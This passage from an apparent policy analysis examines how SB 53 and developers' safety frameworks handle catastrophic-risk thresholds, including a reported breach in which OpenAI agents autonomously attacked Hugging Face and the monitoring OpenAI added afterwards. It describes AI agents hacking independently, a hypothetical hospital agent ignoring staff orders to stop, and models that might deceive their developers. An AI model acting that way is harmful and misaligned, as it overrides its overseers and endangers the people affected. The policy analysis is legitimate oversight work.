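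If a company nevertheless publishes a framework with no threshold for evasion, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document", but would have to persuade a court that the second reading is right. The penalty for breaking one's own framework would not apply, because the company never committed to a threshold for evasion. A company that sets a strict threshold and then ignores it is therefore easier to penalise than one that sets none.

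The ban on misleading statements applies if the company advertises its framework as covering every catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects an employee who works on these risks and reports the omission as a violation. The most promising option is for New York's office to adopt a rule requiring a framework to address each prong or explain why it doesn't.

A missing threshold can lead to enforcement only if someone notices it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A threshold without an adequate test is much harder to spot than a missing one,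 which anyone who reads the framework can see.

### Where the developers' categories are broader

OpenAI's cyber category covers both people who attack others using a model and models that attack on their own. Its Tier 2 refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". If a gang approves every step of a model's attack on a bank, the attack falls outside the autonomous-conduct prong, but Tier 2 still covers the abilities that make the model useful to the gang. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers human attackers, because it refers to "uplift", which means help.

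It isn't clear that California could enforce this broader promise. The penalty applies when a developer fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and the attorney general could argue that this includes everything in the document. OpenAI could reply that the statute defines a framework as protocols for *catastrophic* risks, so a rule about supervised hacking isn't legally part of it, even if it appears in the same document. That argument would be stronger for the section on harmful manipulation, which covers election interference and has no connection to the prongs. The same tests and safeguards cover both supervised and unsupervised hacking, so a court would have trouble separating the two.

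OpenAI and Anthropic also track models' ability to automate AI research. No prong mentions this ability, but it could speed up progress on the abilities behind all three.

### Where they are narrower

OpenAI's paraphrase of the scale condition refers to more than 50 "fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. It introduces this as one of the risks it includes, so the omission may make no difference. Four other gaps are more important:

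- **Internal models.** OpenAI's framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The statute also covers developing, storing and using a model, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release.
- **Help for experts with known weapons.** Tier 2 is about novices and known threats, and the first part of Tier 3 is about experts and new ones. A model that "lowers barriers to experts" belongs in Tier 1, the lowest. A trained chemist who wants to make a known nerve agent could therefore get a great deal of help from a Tier 1 model, although the weapons prong covers experts too.
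- **Nuclear and radiological weapons.** OpenAI has no tier for either. It cites classified knowledge and the difficulty of getting fissile material, which justifies the nuclear omission better than the radiological one.
- **The four crimes.** The tiers for loss of control measure autonomy and stealth. Neither would show whether a model could impersonate a bank's treasurer convincingly enough to steal $1 billion.

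Anthropic's voluntary policy covers only larger disasters than the law does. It defines "catastrophic risk" as dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its threshold for new weapons concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, so a new poison that could kill 500 people would not reach it. Its sabotage threshold concerns a later global catastrophe. A hospital agent that kept changing prescriptions after staff told it to stop could kill 60 patients and still fall far below that threshold. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's definition separately, so the policy's narrower wording is not itself a violation.

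The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's Tier 2 compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with a world that has the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's comparison therefore excludes help that a 2023 chatbot could already give, though that help would still count under the statute.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

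OpenAI's voluntary policy has two levels, High and Critical. In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High for cybersecurity. At that level, the policy calls for several protections, including safeguards for heavy internal use of a model that might deceive the company or work against its intentions. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

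OpenAI responded that the safeguards apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

But OpenAI had not set a level for long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) called it a "research category", an area the company was still studying. An important safeguard therefore depended on an ability with no published threshold, and only OpenAI could decide whether the model had it. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. It also called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague".

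Whether this could violate SB 53 depends partly on which document counted as OpenAI's framework in February, because the Frontier Governance Framework came out three months later. If it was the Preparedness Framework, violating it could lead to a penalty. Misreading it in good faith might not protect OpenAI, since the statute's good-faith exemption covers statements but does not expressly cover failure to comply with the framework.

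The ambiguity could count for or against OpenAI. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Neither principle quite fits a rule that the defendant wrote for itself. However, if ambiguity always favoured the developer, companies would have a good reason to write unclear rules.

The Hugging Face breach made OpenAI's defence harder to maintain because the agents had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. In August, OpenAI gave part of the answer in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which reported that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

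### Whether the models in the breach were "Critical"

The second dispute concerns the higher level, Critical, which has nearly the same definition as Tier 3 of OpenAI's SB 53 framework. A model reaches Critical if it can either exploit, on its own, unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal.

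Several critics thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face had met OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Johnston agreed, on a plain reading, because the agents had spent a weekend trying different routes and combining several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

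Johnston also identified the best counterargument. The first route requires exploits of *all* severity levels, and the breach may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. It is also not obvious that two companies' servers count as "many" critical systems.

The second route fits better. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or gave them a plan for doing so. But OpenAI could dispute whether the strategy was new and whether the target was "hardened", since the agents had found exposed credentials. It could also argue that the threshold describes a single model, while hundreds of agents took part. This argument is weak because the agents were copies of OpenAI's models, and an attacker could run many copies too.

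According to Nolan, the policy commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, and said it would publish its findings after a review.

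OpenAI came closer to an answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, as High. The night before the announcement, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack. The announcement didn't give a level for the model that most concerned the critics, the unreleased research model that had done most of the attacking.

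OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and that it was still holding back the biggest training run it had planned. If the new monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm before they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

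These expensive measures suggest that the threshold did affect the company's behaviour. Training that met the new requirements could continue, so the measures were not a complete halt. The policy's wording arguably allows this, since it requires OpenAI only to have "specified" the necessary safeguards before development resumes.

The episode also shows how much a model's classification depends on the standard of proof. For Astra, OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Its SB 53 framework similarly describes treating a model as past a threshold when the company can't rule that out. If OpenAI had publicly applied the same standard to the research model in July, the remaining doubts about "many" systems and "all severity levels" would have been reasons to treat that model as Critical.

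By then, however, the promise to halt development was in the voluntary policy. The SB 53 framework has the same threshold but no equivalent promise. Under it, OpenAI will not *deploy* a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but the research model was not for deployment. The attorney general would therefore have struggled to penalise OpenAI for continuing to develop that model, even if everyone had agreed that it was Critical.

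### Whether developers should write their own thresholds

The best argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they know things a legislature doesn't. OpenAI changed its view of Astra after a few days of internal tests and announced the change within a day. No legislature could have updated a statute that quickly, and a threshold written into law in 2025 might have relied on a benchmark that every leading model now passes. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53's approach on the grounds that companies have much of the relevant expertise.

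A company can also respond to an unexpected result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Google DeepMind had an "alert threshold" below its main cyber threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, so the company tested more often and brought forward its safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and a developer is well placed to decide how much warning it needs.

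Companies have an interest in how capability thresholds are interpreted, because a threshold can delay a product or stop a valuable training run, and their own employees do the interpreting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that companies prefer flexible frameworks that let them make decisions independently. That preference can be reasonable and still produce thresholds that rarely restrict what companies do.

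Vague wording makes this more likely, because "severe scale", "reasonably hardened" and "holistic judgment" all leave the decision to the company. Anthropic fairly argues that it needs flexibility because AI is changing too quickly to specify in advance exactly which tests will settle the matter. It also acknowledges the drawback that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

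Competition adds to the problem. Anterola and colleagues warn that if outsiders can't compare thresholds, a company can weaken its own while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, which gives the rivals a reason to do the same. Anthropic defends its latest policy on related grounds, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a good argument for common rules and shows why a company's own threshold is a weak substitute for them.

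Developers can revise their thresholds too. Anterola and colleagues found that an earlier version of Anthropic's voluntary policy named sophisticated cyberattacks as a danger but put off setting a threshold, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that models are approaching or reaching Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

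Such a revision can make a policy stricter, and OpenAI's new monitoring goes further than its old policy did. But a company that rewrites a threshold just as its models reach it will struggle to convince outsiders that the timing is innocent. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change, but no one has to approve the change, and the requirement doesn't apply to a separate voluntary policy.

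Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum level with a shared way of measuring it, and each company could set stricter thresholds. Their own results show how difficult this would be. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in annual worldwide damage, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other numbers are their own illustrative assumptions, so a legal minimum based on these figures would look more precise than it was. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

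Outside checks on the developers' own thresholds have more support. Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results.

A smaller change would address much of what was in dispute in the two OpenAI cases. Before testing a model, a developer could tell the state which tests it will use for each prong, what result would cross each threshold, and what safeguards would follow. It could still change the tests when they became obsolete and keep details confidential where publishing them would help attackers. In February, such a record would have shown what OpenAI meant by long-range autonomy, and in July it would have shown which exploits counted as "all severity levels". New York's office may already be able to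 require this, since the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.
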